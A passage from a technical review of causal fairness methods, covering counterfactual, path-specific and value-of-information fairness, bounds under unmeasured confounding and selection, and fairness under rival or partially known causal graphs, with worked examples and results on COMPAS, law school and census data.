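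Path-specific fairness, offered in another reply as a less demanding requirement, still produced a lottery in the simulation when the only forbidden path ran from race through opportunities to the test score. The college observes only race and the score, and the forbidden path runs through the score. If the college could measure preparation directly, it could admit the best-prepared applicants, because preparation keeps its actual value when the fairness test changes race along the forbidden path. Permitting a path helps only if the decision-maker can observe something that no forbidden path affects.

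*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (2023) uses the same admissions example to propose a different measure. It compares each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with what the rate would be if the college did not exist. Many policies that no other policy dominates are perfectly fair by this measure, but the measure only covers effects on groups and guarantees nothing to individuals.

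### When the utility itself is unfair

The domination theorem takes the decision-maker's goals as given. In *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2026) argue that the unfairness often comes from those goals. They describe an employer who hires based on application material and wants to serve as many customers as possible, so a worker's value to the employer is the quality of their work times their hours. The protected attribute is whether the person will take parental leave. Future leave has no effect on the application, so any policy based on the application is counterfactually fair, including one that uses age and gender to guess who will take leave.

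Jørgensen and colleagues ask the designer to name the *essential features*, which would be legitimate to use even if they correlated strongly with the protected attribute. In this case the essential feature is quality of work. The utility is fair if an employer who already knew these features could not do better by also learning the protected attribute. They call this *value of information fairness*.

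Suppose a good worker serves 10 customers an hour and averages 40 hours a week without leave or 30 with it. The worker is worth 400 or 300 customers a week, so the employer has a reason to predict leave. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest replacing each worker's hours with their difference from the average for people with the same leave status. If hours depend only on leave, this difference averages zero for everyone. Leave then no longer affects a worker's value, but neither does quality, since a worker who serves 5 customers an hour is also worth zero. Adding back the overall average, which is 35 hours if half of the workers take leave, solves this problem. The good worker is then worth 350 and the other 175, with or without leave.

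Another simulation models a mathematics department that admits exactly half of 100,000 applicants, with the test score as the essential feature. The original utility counts graduates. The modified utility subtracts 0.07 for each majority applicant admitted, which is enough that knowing the protected attribute adds no value once the test score is known.

| | Original utility | Modified utility |
|---|---|---|
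| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority graduates | 5,067 | 5,461 |
| Majority graduates | 20,603 | 20,112 |
| All graduates | 25,670 | 25,573 |

The department loses 97 graduates in total. The majority loses 2,057 places and 491 graduates, while the minority gains the same number of places and 394 graduates. Because the method changes the weights and then maximises, it avoids policies that do worse on both goals.

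Jørgensen and colleagues present this as a principled way to choose the weight λ, which Nilforoshan and colleagues left open. It removes an arbitrary number, but the result depends heavily on which features count as essential. If graduation were the essential feature, the original utility would already be fair and the correction would be zero.

The same issue arises in the test on the COMPAS data, where the only feature treated as essential was whether the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony. The modified utility lowered the average predicted risk for Black defendants from 0.56 to 0.44 and left it at 0.43 for white defendants. The average squared error rose from 0.205 to 0.215, compared with 0.250 for giving everybody the same prediction. A court that also considered prior offences essential might get a different correction.

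Value of information fairness is a separate standard from counterfactual fairness. In one example, each group's grades have a fixed bias and their own random noise. Subtracting the bias and admitting everyone above a cutoff satisfies value of information fairness, while counterfactual fairness allows only a lottery. Path-specific fairness can be too strict for the same reason. If a hospital's interview ratings have no systematic bias but the noise in them differs by group, forbidding the path through the ratings would probably require the hospital to ignore them.

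### Incentives to respond to the protected attribute

The causal graph can sometimes show whether fairness conflicts with a goal. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) say that a policy responds to A if changing A would change the decision for some setting of the background factors. A has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. They prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair if and only if A has a response incentive. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) had stated the equivalent result that some optimal policy is counterfactually fair exactly when A has no response incentive.

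In one example, a university predicts students' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and later grades. Gender affects none of these. A predictor could use gender, but this would not make it more accurate, so there is no incentive to respond to gender. There can be an incentive to respond to race through its effect on which school a student attends.

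You can check a graph for a response incentive by removing the arrow into the decision from every input that adds nothing once the other inputs are known. If no directed path from A to the decision remains, no response incentive is possible. Otherwise, some equations that fit the graph produce an incentive, though the actual ones may not.

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the school from the inputs. This removes the incentive but leaves gender as the only input, and gender doesn't help predict grades. The best predictor then gives every student the same grade, so the university, like the college with its lottery, can't distinguish students who are likely to do well from those who aren't.

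Changing the objective can be less wasteful. In the red-car example, the insurer removes the incentive by adding A as an input. In the arrest example, the most accurate formula depends on A even with both inputs, because A affects the outcome itself. The city therefore has to change the prediction target from arrests (4U + A) to arrests without the effect of A (4U). The most accurate formula is then also fair, without a constraint. But it predicts actual arrests less accurately than the original formula, with an average squared error of 1 instead of 0.

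A designer who is free to choose the objective can remove the system's incentive to find substitutes for the protected attribute. This is the main advantage over adding a constraint, which leaves the incentive in place and has to block every substitute. Carey and colleagues point out that the designer can also check for an incentive before training any model.

The designer still has to deal with ties between optimal policies. If there is no incentive to use A, at least one optimal policy is fair, but others may use A without any benefit. For example, if all applicants look equally good, admitting only men is as profitable as a lottery. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also require the policy to ignore any input that does not improve the result. The theorem also assumes that the system finds an optimal policy. A badly trained system may respond to A even when doing so does not improve the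 result.

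## Measuring how far hidden causes could undo the fairness

Every method so far computes counterfactuals from a causal model, and a policy that passes the fairness test under one model can fail it under another. Some mistakes in a model show up in the data, as when the error terms in the law school experiment differed between groups. Others can't be detected from any data, so an institution can only work out how much unfairness they could cause.

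### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Toss a fair coin for each person and let U be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Nobody observes U, but a bank observes a feature X that depends on it. Here are two possible models of X:

- **Model 1:** X = U.
- **Model 2:** X = U when A = 0, and X = 1 − U when A = 1.

Under both models, half of each group has X = 1. Even randomly assigning A would give the same result under both, because reversing the outcome of a fair coin toss leaves heads and tails equally likely.

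Suppose the bank approves everyone with X = 1. In model 1, changing a person's A does not change X, so the rule is counterfactually fair. In model 2, changing A flips X for everybody, so every applicant would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other group. The two models correspond to ρ = 1 and ρ = −1 in Silva's counterexample, where ρ was the correlation between a person's background factors in the two worlds.

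Data can still rule out some possibilities. They show how many people would have X = 1 under each value of A, but not how many would have X = 1 under both. If 80% would have X = 1 with A = 0 and 30% with A = 1, then X must change for at least 50% of people and could change for up to 90%. In the coin example, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Equal approval rates don't prove that a rule is fair, but if nothing else in the model affects A, they may limit how many people's decisions depend on A. For example, if a bank approves 5% of each group, at most 10% of people could have received a different decision with another value of A.

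### Bounds from the causal graph

A quantity is *identified* if the causal graph and unlimited data would determine its value. In *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) ask when a person's counterfactual chance of a favourable decision is identified. They describe the person by a profile, a list of some or all of the person's features. The chance is identified only if the profile leaves out every feature that A affects and that influences the prediction. But the 2017 definition puts all features in the profile, so without further assumptions about the equations, the chance is unidentified whenever the formula uses anything that A affects.

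Wu, Zhang and Wu therefore calculate a range. Let b be the features in the formula that A affects, and w the ones it does not affect. For a person with protected attribute a, the chance of approval with a′ satisfies

min P(Ŷ = 1 | a′, w, b′) ≤ P(Ŷ(a′) = 1 | w, b, a) ≤ max P(Ŷ = 1 | a′, w, b′),

where the minimum and maximum run over all values b′ that the affected features could take. If the profile leaves out part of w, the outer terms become averages over the missing features. Huang and colleagues use the same bounds in F-UCB, with an action's expected reward in place of the chance of approval.

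Suppose a lender's program sets each applicant's chance of approval based on their sex, age group and whether they have a permanent job. A woman with a permanent job has a 45% chance. Nobody knows whether she would have had that job as a man, so the lender must consider both possibilities. The table shows three programs the lender might be using, with a tolerance τ of 10 percentage points.

| Men her age with a permanent job | Men her age without one | How much her chance would change as a man | Verdict |
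|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | −5 to +5 points | Fair |
| 70% | 60% | +15 to +25 points | Unfair |
| 70% | 40% | −5 to +25 points | Undetermined |

Wu, Zhang and Wu tested the bounds on simulated records, where they knew the true counterfactuals. The records covered four kinds of people, and τ was 0.05.

| Profile | Lower bound | True difference | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.328 | 0.399 |
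| 2 | 0.177 | 0.467 | 0.471 |
| 3 | −0.082 | −0.038 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.374 |

The bounds prove unfairness for three of the four profiles. They are less conservative than they appear, because for profiles 2 and 4 the true value lies at or very near one end of the range.

Wu, Zhang and Wu also use the bounds to build a fair classifier. They adjust the decisions of any existing classifier by linear programming, so that even the worst case stays within the tolerance. They compared this method with two from the 2017 paper, using logistic regression each time. The second dataset is Adult, a set of US census records used to train programs to predict income.

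| Method | Largest true unfairness, simulated data | Accuracy, simulated data | Accuracy, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 1.00 | 60.4% | 77.2% |
| Only features that A does not affect | 0.00 | 56.6% | 66.9% |
| Error terms from an additive model | 1.00 | 59.7% | 73.9% |
| Adjusted with the bounds | 0.05 | 62.5% | 69.5% |

An unfairness of 1.00 means that for at least one profile, the decision would certainly have been reversed. The additive model failed this badly because the simulated world was not additive. On the Adult data, guarding against the worst case lowers accuracy by almost eight percentage points, but dropping every feature that sex affects lowers it more.

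*PC-Fairness* (2019) extends the approach to path-specific fairness. It searches for the causal models with the most and the least unfairness among all those that match the graph and the data. To make the search manageable, it sorts people by how each variable would respond to its causes. If A and X can each be only 0 or 1, there are only four kinds of people: those whose X is always 1, always 0, always equal to A, or always the opposite of A.

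Wu, Zhang and Wu's formula assumes that the background factors of different variables are independent. It therefore covers uncertainty like that in the coin example, but not *unmeasured confounding*, where the model leaves out an unobserved common cause.

### Letting the error terms correlate

Statisticians have long asked how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a finding, as Jerome Cornfield did for smoking and lung cancer. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to predictors built from error terms.

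Their main example is again the law school data, with race as the protected attribute. Race affects a student's earlier grades (G) and entrance exam score (L), and G also affects L. The working model treats the error terms of G and L as independent. A hidden cause such as family support might raise both, in which case the errors would be correlated. The procedure measures what would happen to the predictor if they were:

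1. **Build the fair predictor.** Fit the working model, calculate each student's two error terms and train a formula that predicts first-year grades from them.
2. **Fit a second model.** Choose a correlation p between the error terms and refit the equations with p fixed.
3. **Generate counterfactuals.** Use the second model to work out the grades and exam score each student would have had with a different race.
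4. **Predict again.** Calculate the counterfactual student's error terms with the *working* model, since the law school would be using that one, and apply the formula.
5. **Measure the change.** Square the difference between the two predictions and average it over all students.

Kilbertus and colleagues call the result counterfactual unfairness, or CFU. Repeating the steps for many values of the correlation p gives a curve of CFU against p. A law school can use the curve to find the CFU at the strongest correlation it considers plausible. It can also start from a CFU it would find unacceptable and ask experts whether the correlation that would produce it is realistic.

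With three or more features, trying every combination of correlations takes too long. Setting them all to the limit doesn't always work either, because some combinations are impossible. For example, if one error term has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, those two must also be correlated. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore search for the worst combination by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the correlations in the direction that increases CFU.

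### The two experiments

In the law school data, CFU rises noticeably as p moves away from zero, then only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and more sharply again near 1. Negative correlations produce less unfairness than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the initial jump comes from a slight misfit of the model and the final rise from numerical instability as the errors become almost perfectly correlated.

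The second experiment used the 2014 staff survey of the UK's National Health Service. The task was to predict employees' health from their race and their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation. All three error terms could be correlated. The curve again rose early, levelled off and then rose slightly at the end.

There is a reason to doubt the middle of these curves as well as their ends. Take these invented equations with independent errors:

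G = A + ε and L = G + A + η.

Now suppose that the error in L is really δ = η + 0.5ε. If ε and η have equal variance, the two errors have a correlation of about 0.45. The equations that fit the same data are then

G = A + ε and L = 0.5G + 1.5A + δ.

One student has A = 0, G = 1 and L = 3. With independent errors, ε = 1 and η = 2, so changing A to 1 gives G = 2 and L = 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. With correlated errors, δ = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the same change gives G = 2 and L = 1 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 5. The hidden cause changes how much of A's effect on L goes through G, but not the total effect, so the fair predictor remains fair.

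The same algebra works for any correlation between −1 and 1 if three conditions hold: the errors are normally distributed, the graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, and the equations are flexible enough to absorb the change. In both experiments, Kilbertus and colleagues assume normal errors, fit polynomials and use graphs with all the arrows, so both curves should in theory be flat at zero. They probably depart from zero because the fitting penalises large weights and so treats equivalent sets of equations differently. In the example, the weight that moves from one arrow to another is p/√(1 − p²), which is 0.58 at p = 0.5 and 7.0 at p = 0.99. This would explain why the curves turn upward at the end.

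Correlated errors matter for path-specific fairness. If a school allows race to influence its decisions through earlier grades, the student's grade G stays at 1 when race A changes. The student's exam score is then 4 if the errors are independent but 4.5 if they are correlated.

Hidden causes can also matter when A affects L only through G. Suppose A is 1 or −1 and the true equation is L = G + δ. If A and the errors in G and L each have a variance of 1, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, regressing L on G gives a slope of 1.25 instead of 1. Switching A from −1 to 1 raises G and L by 2 each, so the working model's error term, L − 1.25G, falls by 0.5. But the average of this term also differs by 0.5 between the groups, so an ordinary test for demographic parity would detect the problem.

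### The comparison with ordinary predictors

Kilbertus and colleagues also trained two ordinary predictors, one on all the features and one on everything except race. Both had higher unfairness scores than the fair predictor at every level of confounding. The researchers conclude that the fair predictor remains fairer even when confounding is strong.

Kilbertus and colleagues measured unfairness differently for the ordinary predictors. They took the average squared difference between each predictor's predictions and the fair predictor's predictions for the same real students, without changing anyone's race. They chose this measure because they think what matters in practice is how far a prediction departs from a fair one.

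The red-car example shows how misleading this can be. The fair formula there was 3X − 3A.

| Formula | Average squared distance from the fair formula | Average squared change when A changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5X | 4.5 | 9 |
| The same premium for everyone | 9 | 0 |

Measured by distance, a single premium is twice as unfair as 1.5X, although of the two only the single premium ignores race completely. For a real comparison, a law school would also need to put the ordinary predictors through steps 3 to 5.

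### Hidden causes shared with the protected attribute

A hidden cause undermines fairness more if it is related to the protected attribute, A. Suppose A is 1 or −1 and the average test scores of the two groups differ by 2 points. A model that omits confounding treats the whole gap as an effect of A, so it replaces each score X with X − A.

Now suppose A causes only half of the gap, and the other half comes from family wealth, which is related to A but not affected by it. Changing a person's A from −1 to 1 would then raise their score by 1 point, but the formula would subtract 2 more points, so their adjusted score would fall by 1. The two groups can still have identical distributions of adjusted scores, so a parity test would not detect this. A university that also wanted to protect applicants from the effects of family wealth would have a reason to remove the whole gap, but it should say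 so in its causal model.

In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) study how hidden causes of this kind affect path-specific fairness. They allow the protected attribute to share a hidden cause with the outcome, with the variables in between, or with the observed common causes, and they don't assume additive errors. A parameter Γ limits how strongly the hidden cause can be related to the protected attribute, and Γ = 1 means the two are unrelated. If the two groups are equally large and Γ = 2, a given value of the hidden cause can be up to one-third more or less common among a group's actual members than it would be if everyone were assigned to that group.

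For each Γ, the method gives the largest and smallest possible effect along each path, and it can train a neural network to keep the worst case within a limit. Schröder and colleagues tested this on simulated data with a hidden cause behind the direct effect:

| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair if there is no hidden cause | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
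| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

Ordinary fair training produced most of the improvement in the indirect effect, but only the worst-case method removed the direct effect. The ordinary fair predictor's direct effect varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, so five runs are too few to determine exactly how much protection the worst-case method adds.

They also predicted sentences for drug offenders from a US survey of prisoners. The ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the worst-case method predicted similar sentences for both. Nobody knows the true causal effects in these records, so these results don't show that the worst-case method's predictions are fair.

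### Recent methods

A more recent method, from *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025), drops the sensitivity parameter. It draws thousands of causal models that fit the records, including models with hidden common causes, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. The method works for variables with a limited number of possible values. Rho and colleagues prove that it can then represent every possible hidden cause by a variable that also has a limited number of values, such as 17 when there are four yes-or-no variables.

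They applied it to COMPAS, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. For women with a misdemeanour charge and at most two prior offences, being male would have raised the probability of a high score by between 8 and 47 percentage points. For women with a felony charge and more than two prior offences, it would have lowered that probability by between 2 and 41 points. These ranges establish the direction of the effect but leave its size largely uncertain.

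Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race, even though Black defendants were about 25 points more likely than others to get a high score. This conclusion comes entirely from their COMPAS graph, which has no directed path from race to the score, so hidden common causes must account for the whole gap. Yet the paper's introductory diagram has an arrow from race to prior criminal record, because judges may treat the same act more strictly depending on the defendant's race. If the COMPAS graph included that arrow, the same data could imply a large counterfactual effect.

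The 95% range also depends on the probability the method assigns to each model before it uses any data. More records don't remove this dependence if the competing models fit them equally well, as in the coin example. An auditor who needs a guarantee should use the full range, which Rho and colleagues say their method can approximate.

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) makes sensitivity analysis part of an audit. It repeats the fairness test for confounding strengths from 0 to 1.5, with a tolerance of 0.05. In one test case, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the unfairness was still about 0.21 at the greatest strength, so the verdict remained "non-compliant" at every strength tested. The auditor still has to judge whether a real hidden cause could be stronger than 1.5, which is hard unless the scale refers to something familiar, such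 as the influence of an observed variable.

### People who are missing from the data

The law school data include only people who went to law school. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) argue that such selection can produce wrong counterfactuals even if the causal model is right for the whole population.

Suppose sex has no effect on test scores. Among both men and women, half score 50, a quarter score 60, an eighth score 70, and so on. All the men apply to law school, but discouragement leads women to apply only if they score at least 60. Among the women who apply, half score 60, a quarter score 70, and so on, which is the men's distribution moved up by 10 points.

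An additive model fits the applicants perfectly and implies that being a woman adds 10 points. It gives a woman who scored 60 the same error term as a man who scored 50, so a predictor based on error terms makes the same prediction for both. If she had been a man, she would still have scored 60 and would have received a higher prediction. The predictor is therefore unfair to her, and no test on the applicants' records can detect this.

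Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic give a similar example about disability. An applicant who can study for only half as many hours as others and still gets good enough grades to apply is probably exceptional. The model would treat this person as an average applicant without the disability.

They show exactly when selection is harmless, assuming that sex at birth is as good as random in the whole population. Let S be 1 for people in the data. For every person with sex a and features x, the following must hold:

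P(S(a) = 1 | x, a) / P(S = 1 | a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | x, a) / P(S = 1 | a′).

Each side divides the person's chance of being in the data by the average chance for that sex. For a woman with a score of 60, the left side is 1 / 0.5 = 2 and the right side is 1 / 1 = 1, so the condition fails. A census or a random sample satisfies it. Otherwise, selection that depends on both sex and the features would have to balance out exactly, which is unlikely.

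The condition also leads to a test, but it requires information about people outside the dataset. When women are less likely than men to be in the data, the test uses the ratio of women's rate of inclusion to men's. If any kind of woman has a chance of inclusion above this ratio, no model with independent background factors can give the right counterfactuals. In the Adult data, which Wu, Zhang and Wu also used, the ratio is about 0.48. The dataset includes everyone in the census records who meets certain conditions, such as working at least some hours, so women who meet them have a chance of 1 and the data fail the test.

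For the law school data, the ratio is 0.753. It seems unlikely that any kind of woman has more than a 75% chance of going to law school, so the test probably can't reject the model. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic warn that passing the test is not good evidence that the model is right. They prove that if the model is wrong, a predictor that is fair according to it guarantees only demographic parity among the people in the data.

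Their analysis leaves out race because they do not think it is as good as randomly assigned, even in the whole population. A child's race is related to the family's education, income and neighbourhood from birth, so hidden causes shared with A are a problem before any selection.

In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) calculate how much selection could matter. They reviewed datasets commonly used to study fairness and found selection problems in 85% of those connected to a real decision, including the law school data. They measure counterfactual unfairness as the share of people whose decision would change if A changed. If this share is known for the people in the data, its possible range for everyone widens in direct proportion to the number of people missing from the data.

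For example, suppose that 5% of decisions in the data would change and that the data leave out 10% of the relevant population. The overall share is 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% if none of the missing people's decisions would change, and 4.5% + 10% = 14.5% if all of them would. Which population is relevant depends on the purpose. If a school wants to be fair to its current applicants, its data may leave out only a few people. If it also cares about people it has discouraged from applying, the data could leave out so many that the range is too wide to be useful.

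## Satisfying the requirement under several rival causal models

A sensitivity analysis can show how much damage a hidden cause might do within one causal graph, but people often disagree about the graph itself. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) describes a university that selects students for an honours programme by predicting who will graduate on time. The university believes that race affects whether a student needs a job, and that a job affects how much the student studies. A critic might say that race also affects study directly, or that a job lowers the chance of graduating even for students who study just as much. Someone else might accept the graph but argue that hours of study are a student's own achievement, so they should stay the same in the counterfactual.

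Each position implies a different causal model, and a formula that is counterfactually fair under one may be unfair under another. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) cites research in which small changes to the assumed graph led to large disagreements about fairness. Leaving the choice of model to an algorithm doesn't settle the matter, since the cited research also found that different algorithms produced different graphs from the same data.

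### Why exact fairness under every model is too strict

Suppose A is 1 or −1 and a lender observes one feature, X. One expert thinks X = A + U and another thinks X = 2A + U. Switching A from 1 to −1 lowers X by 2 in the first expert's model and by 4 in the second's.

An applicant with A = 1 and X = 3 must get the same score as somebody with A = −1 and X = 1 to satisfy the first expert, and the same score as somebody with A = −1 and X = −1 to satisfy the second. Those two people must then have equal scores, although they belong to the same group and differ by 2 on X. The argument works for any X, so scores within each group must repeat every 2 points. If the score must never fall as X rises, it has to be constant.

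Russell and colleagues point out that each extra model adds constraints, until only constant predictions satisfy them all. However, the lender can always use a feature that A does not affect in any of the models.

### Approximate fairness, with a penalty for each model

Russell and colleagues therefore relax the requirement. Let f(x, a) be the prediction and x(a′) the features the person would have had with protected attribute a′. The prediction is *(ε, δ)-approximately counterfactually fair* if

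P(|f(x(a), a) − f(x(a′), a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ

for every person and every other value a′. The tolerance ε is how much the prediction may change when A changes, and δ is the largest acceptable probability of a bigger change. If a model gives exact counterfactuals, only ε matters.

Training then minimises

average prediction error + λ × Σⱼ average of max{0, |change under model j| − ε},

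where the sum runs over the rival models. With ε = 0.1, a prediction that would change from 0.60 to 0.45 adds 0.05 to the penalty, and one that would change to 0.55 adds nothing. If a model yields a distribution of counterfactuals, the method averages the penalty over draws from it. Simply counting violations would be more direct, but a count jumps from 0 to 1 and gives the training procedure no slope to follow.

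The weight λ sets how much fairness counts relative to accuracy. If it is too small, predictions exceed the tolerance, and if it is too large, they lose accuracy unnecessarily and the computation becomes unstable. Russell and colleagues train a predictor for each of many values of λ and keep the smallest λ whose predictor stays within the tolerance.

Suppose the lender compromises between the two experts' models by using the score k(X − 1.5A). Changing A from −1 to 1 then lowers the score by k under the first model and raises it by k under the second. No other correction for A gives a smaller worst-case change. If ε is 0.5, k can be at most 0.5. As ε approaches zero, k must too, until the lender can't use X at all.

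The method needs counterfactuals only during training. Once deployed, the predictor takes a person's observed features and protected attribute as input, so it can replace an existing predictor without anyone inferring background factors.

### Experiments on law students and defendants

Russell and colleagues first returned to the law school data, this time with only Black and white students. The rival models were the two from the 2017 paper, one with latent knowledge and one with additive errors. They tried values of λ from 10⁻⁵ to 10¹⁰ and required the tolerance ε to hold for 95% of individuals under both models. Prediction error rose as they tightened ε.

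The second experiment predicted reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida. Both causal models include juvenile and adult criminality as latent variables, but they differ on whether a defendant's charge and criminal record directly affect the COMPAS score. When δ was small, a logistic regression and a neural network both predicted much better than a constant prediction, and they approached the accuracy of unconstrained predictors as ε grew. The neural network benefited more from a larger δ, although the logistic regression matched it at δ = 0.5 and ε of 0.13 or more.

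Some of these settings are lenient. At δ = 0.5, a prediction may change by more than ε with probability 0.5, and 5% of people have no protection. The two models in the second experiment also disagree only mildly, because race affects every observed feature except age in both.

In the NIPS reviews of *When Worlds Collide* (2017), one reviewer wanted a test with many more models than two or three, and another asked how to weight the models. A third objected that the method needs complete models, with equations and distributions as well as arrows. Russell and colleagues had answered that causal discovery algorithms could supply the candidates, but this reviewer pointed out that these algorithms almost never identify a single graph and do not provide the equations.

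### Merging the experts' graphs

Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation*, combine the rival graphs into one. The obvious way is to let the experts vote on each arrow, but this can go wrong. Suppose three experts propose

X → Y → Z, Y → Z → X and Z → X → Y.

Each of the arrows X → Y, Y → Z and Z → X gets two votes out of three, so the majority graph contains a cycle. Bradley, Dietrich and List proved in 2014 that, with three or more variables, no voting rule can at once accept every possible set of graphs, always avoid cycles, decide each arrow only by the votes on that arrow, and not simply copy one expert. Zennaro and Ivanovska give up deciding each arrow only by its own votes. They add arrows in order of their distance from the prediction and aim to skip any that would complete a cycle.

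Two professors, Alice and Bob, design a system for selecting PhD students. They agree that gender affects work experience and that an applicant's department affects their final mark, but only Alice thinks that gender affects the choice of department. The method combines their causal models by vote, keeping only the arrows that both support. It also removes gender, the protected attribute, along with all its descendants. The result depends on whether this happens before or after the vote.

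| Order of steps | Effect of Alice's extra arrow | Inputs left |
|---|---|---|
| Remove, then merge | Removes department and mark | Cover letter |
| Merge, then remove | None, because Bob did not vote for it | Department, mark, cover letter |

Removing first gives a prediction that is fair under both professors' models, but one careless expert can eliminate almost every input. Merging first keeps more information, but guarantees fairness only under the merged graph. If Alice is right, department and mark both carry the influence of gender into the decision. With two experts, this voting rule treats every disagreement about an arrow as evidence that the effect does not exist, which seems the wrong default for a fairness test.

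Their second paper, *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018), averages each expert's score over the removed features and then averages across the experts. In its example, Alice's model originally scored a woman at 4.72 and a man with the same listed features at 2.72, while Bob's scored them at 3.34 and 2.84. After the correction, both applicants get 3.02 from Alice's model and 2.31 from Bob's, for an average of about 2.67. This shows only that applicants with the same listed features get the same score. Under Alice's model, the woman might have chosen another department if she had been a man, which would have changed her score.

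### When only part of the graph is known

With ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs. Causal discovery algorithms search for those that match the pattern of dependence in the data, but several graphs can match equally well. For example,

A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C

all imply that A and C are unrelated once B is known. An algorithm then returns A – B – C, without arrowheads. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports that three well-known algorithms often left directions open in this way on the Adult census data.

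Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, call a feature a *definite descendant* of A if A affects it in every matching graph, a *definite non-descendant* if A affects it in none, and a *possible descendant* otherwise. In A – B – C, both B and C are possible descendants. A prediction that uses only definite non-descendants is counterfactually fair whichever matching graph is true. Adding possible descendants gives the predictor more information but removes this guarantee.

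Knowing that nothing else in the graph affects A resolves all the doubtful cases. The first line must then be A → B, and the second must be B → C, because A → B ← C would make A and C related once B is known, which contradicts the data. The same reasoning applies along every longer path, so each feature becomes either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant of A. The designer can then choose inputs as safely as if the whole graph were known. The assumption is plausible for sex at birth but not for attributes such as disability, which a person's job can cause.

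Zuo and colleagues tested the approach on 100 random graphs with ten variables, without assuming that nothing affects A. They first derived the partial graph from the true one, then repeated the test with a partial graph learned from the data.

| Inputs | Unfairness, correct partial graph | Unfairness, learned graph | RMSE, correct partial graph | RMSE, learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.288 | 0.264 | 0.621 | 0.616 |
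| All except A | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.637 | 0.631 |
| Definite non-descendants and possible descendants | 0.023 | 0.084 | 1.031 | 1.071 |
| Definite non-descendants only | 0.000 | 0.079 | 1.137 | 1.112 |

The guarantee holds only if the partial graph is right. With learned graphs, the strict method was almost as unfair as the relaxed one. The relaxed method's unfairness more than tripled when the graph was learned, although Zuo and colleagues say that learning the graph made little difference to it. The strict method's unfairness also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.215, so the method probably worked well on most graphs and failed badly on some.

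Requiring fairness raised the error very little on records of 395 mathematics pupils. Under the learned graph and the assumption that nothing affects sex, sex affects only study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Leaving out sex and these four features raised the error from 3.49 to 3.51. On the law school data, this method would have no inputs left.

Two later papers aim for a weaker standard, *interventional fairness*, which compares the whole population under each value of A instead of one person in two worlds. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) allows some descendants of A as inputs again and trades accuracy against interventional fairness. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) groups variables into clusters, which makes the graph easier to learn, and penalises the worst case among the adjustments that the partial graph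 allows.

### An audit over hundreds of graphs

An auditor has to judge a program that somebody else has already built. Valério and colleagues offer a method for doing this when the graph is uncertain:

1. State what is known, for instance that nothing else in the graph affects race.
2. Draw many random samples, with replacement, from the training records. Run a discovery algorithm on each sample and list every graph that matches the result.
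3. Fit linear equations to each graph and compute each test person's counterfactual features.
4. Run the program on the counterfactual features and compare the decisions.

The *positive switch rate* is the share of people with a negative prediction who would have had a positive one with the other value of A. The *negative switch rate* is the share of people with a positive prediction who would have had a negative one. If a program rejects 200 women and would have accepted 30 of them if they had been men, its positive switch rate for women is 15%. The audit reports the average of each rate across the graphs and the range that covers 95% of them.

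Valério and colleagues trained three programs to predict reoffending from the Broward County records, without race as an input. A positive prediction is a prediction that the defendant will reoffend. Under the constraint that nothing affects race, age or sex, the procedure produced 352 causal graphs.

| Program | Positive switch rate, white defendants if Black | Negative switch rate, Black defendants if white |
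|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5–29.1%) | 39.1% (37.4–41.7%) |
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7–42.3%) | 37.2% (36.7–37.3%) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8–28.8%) | 28.2% (28.2–28.2%) |

The ranges are narrow, so the differences between these graphs hardly affect the verdict. But the ranges cover only graphs that satisfy the auditor's constraints, with linear equations and no hidden common causes. Rho and colleagues judged COMPAS itself to be fair with respect to race because their graph had no directed path from race to the score. Testing even hundreds of graphs does not establish fairness under the disputed graph if that graph was left out.

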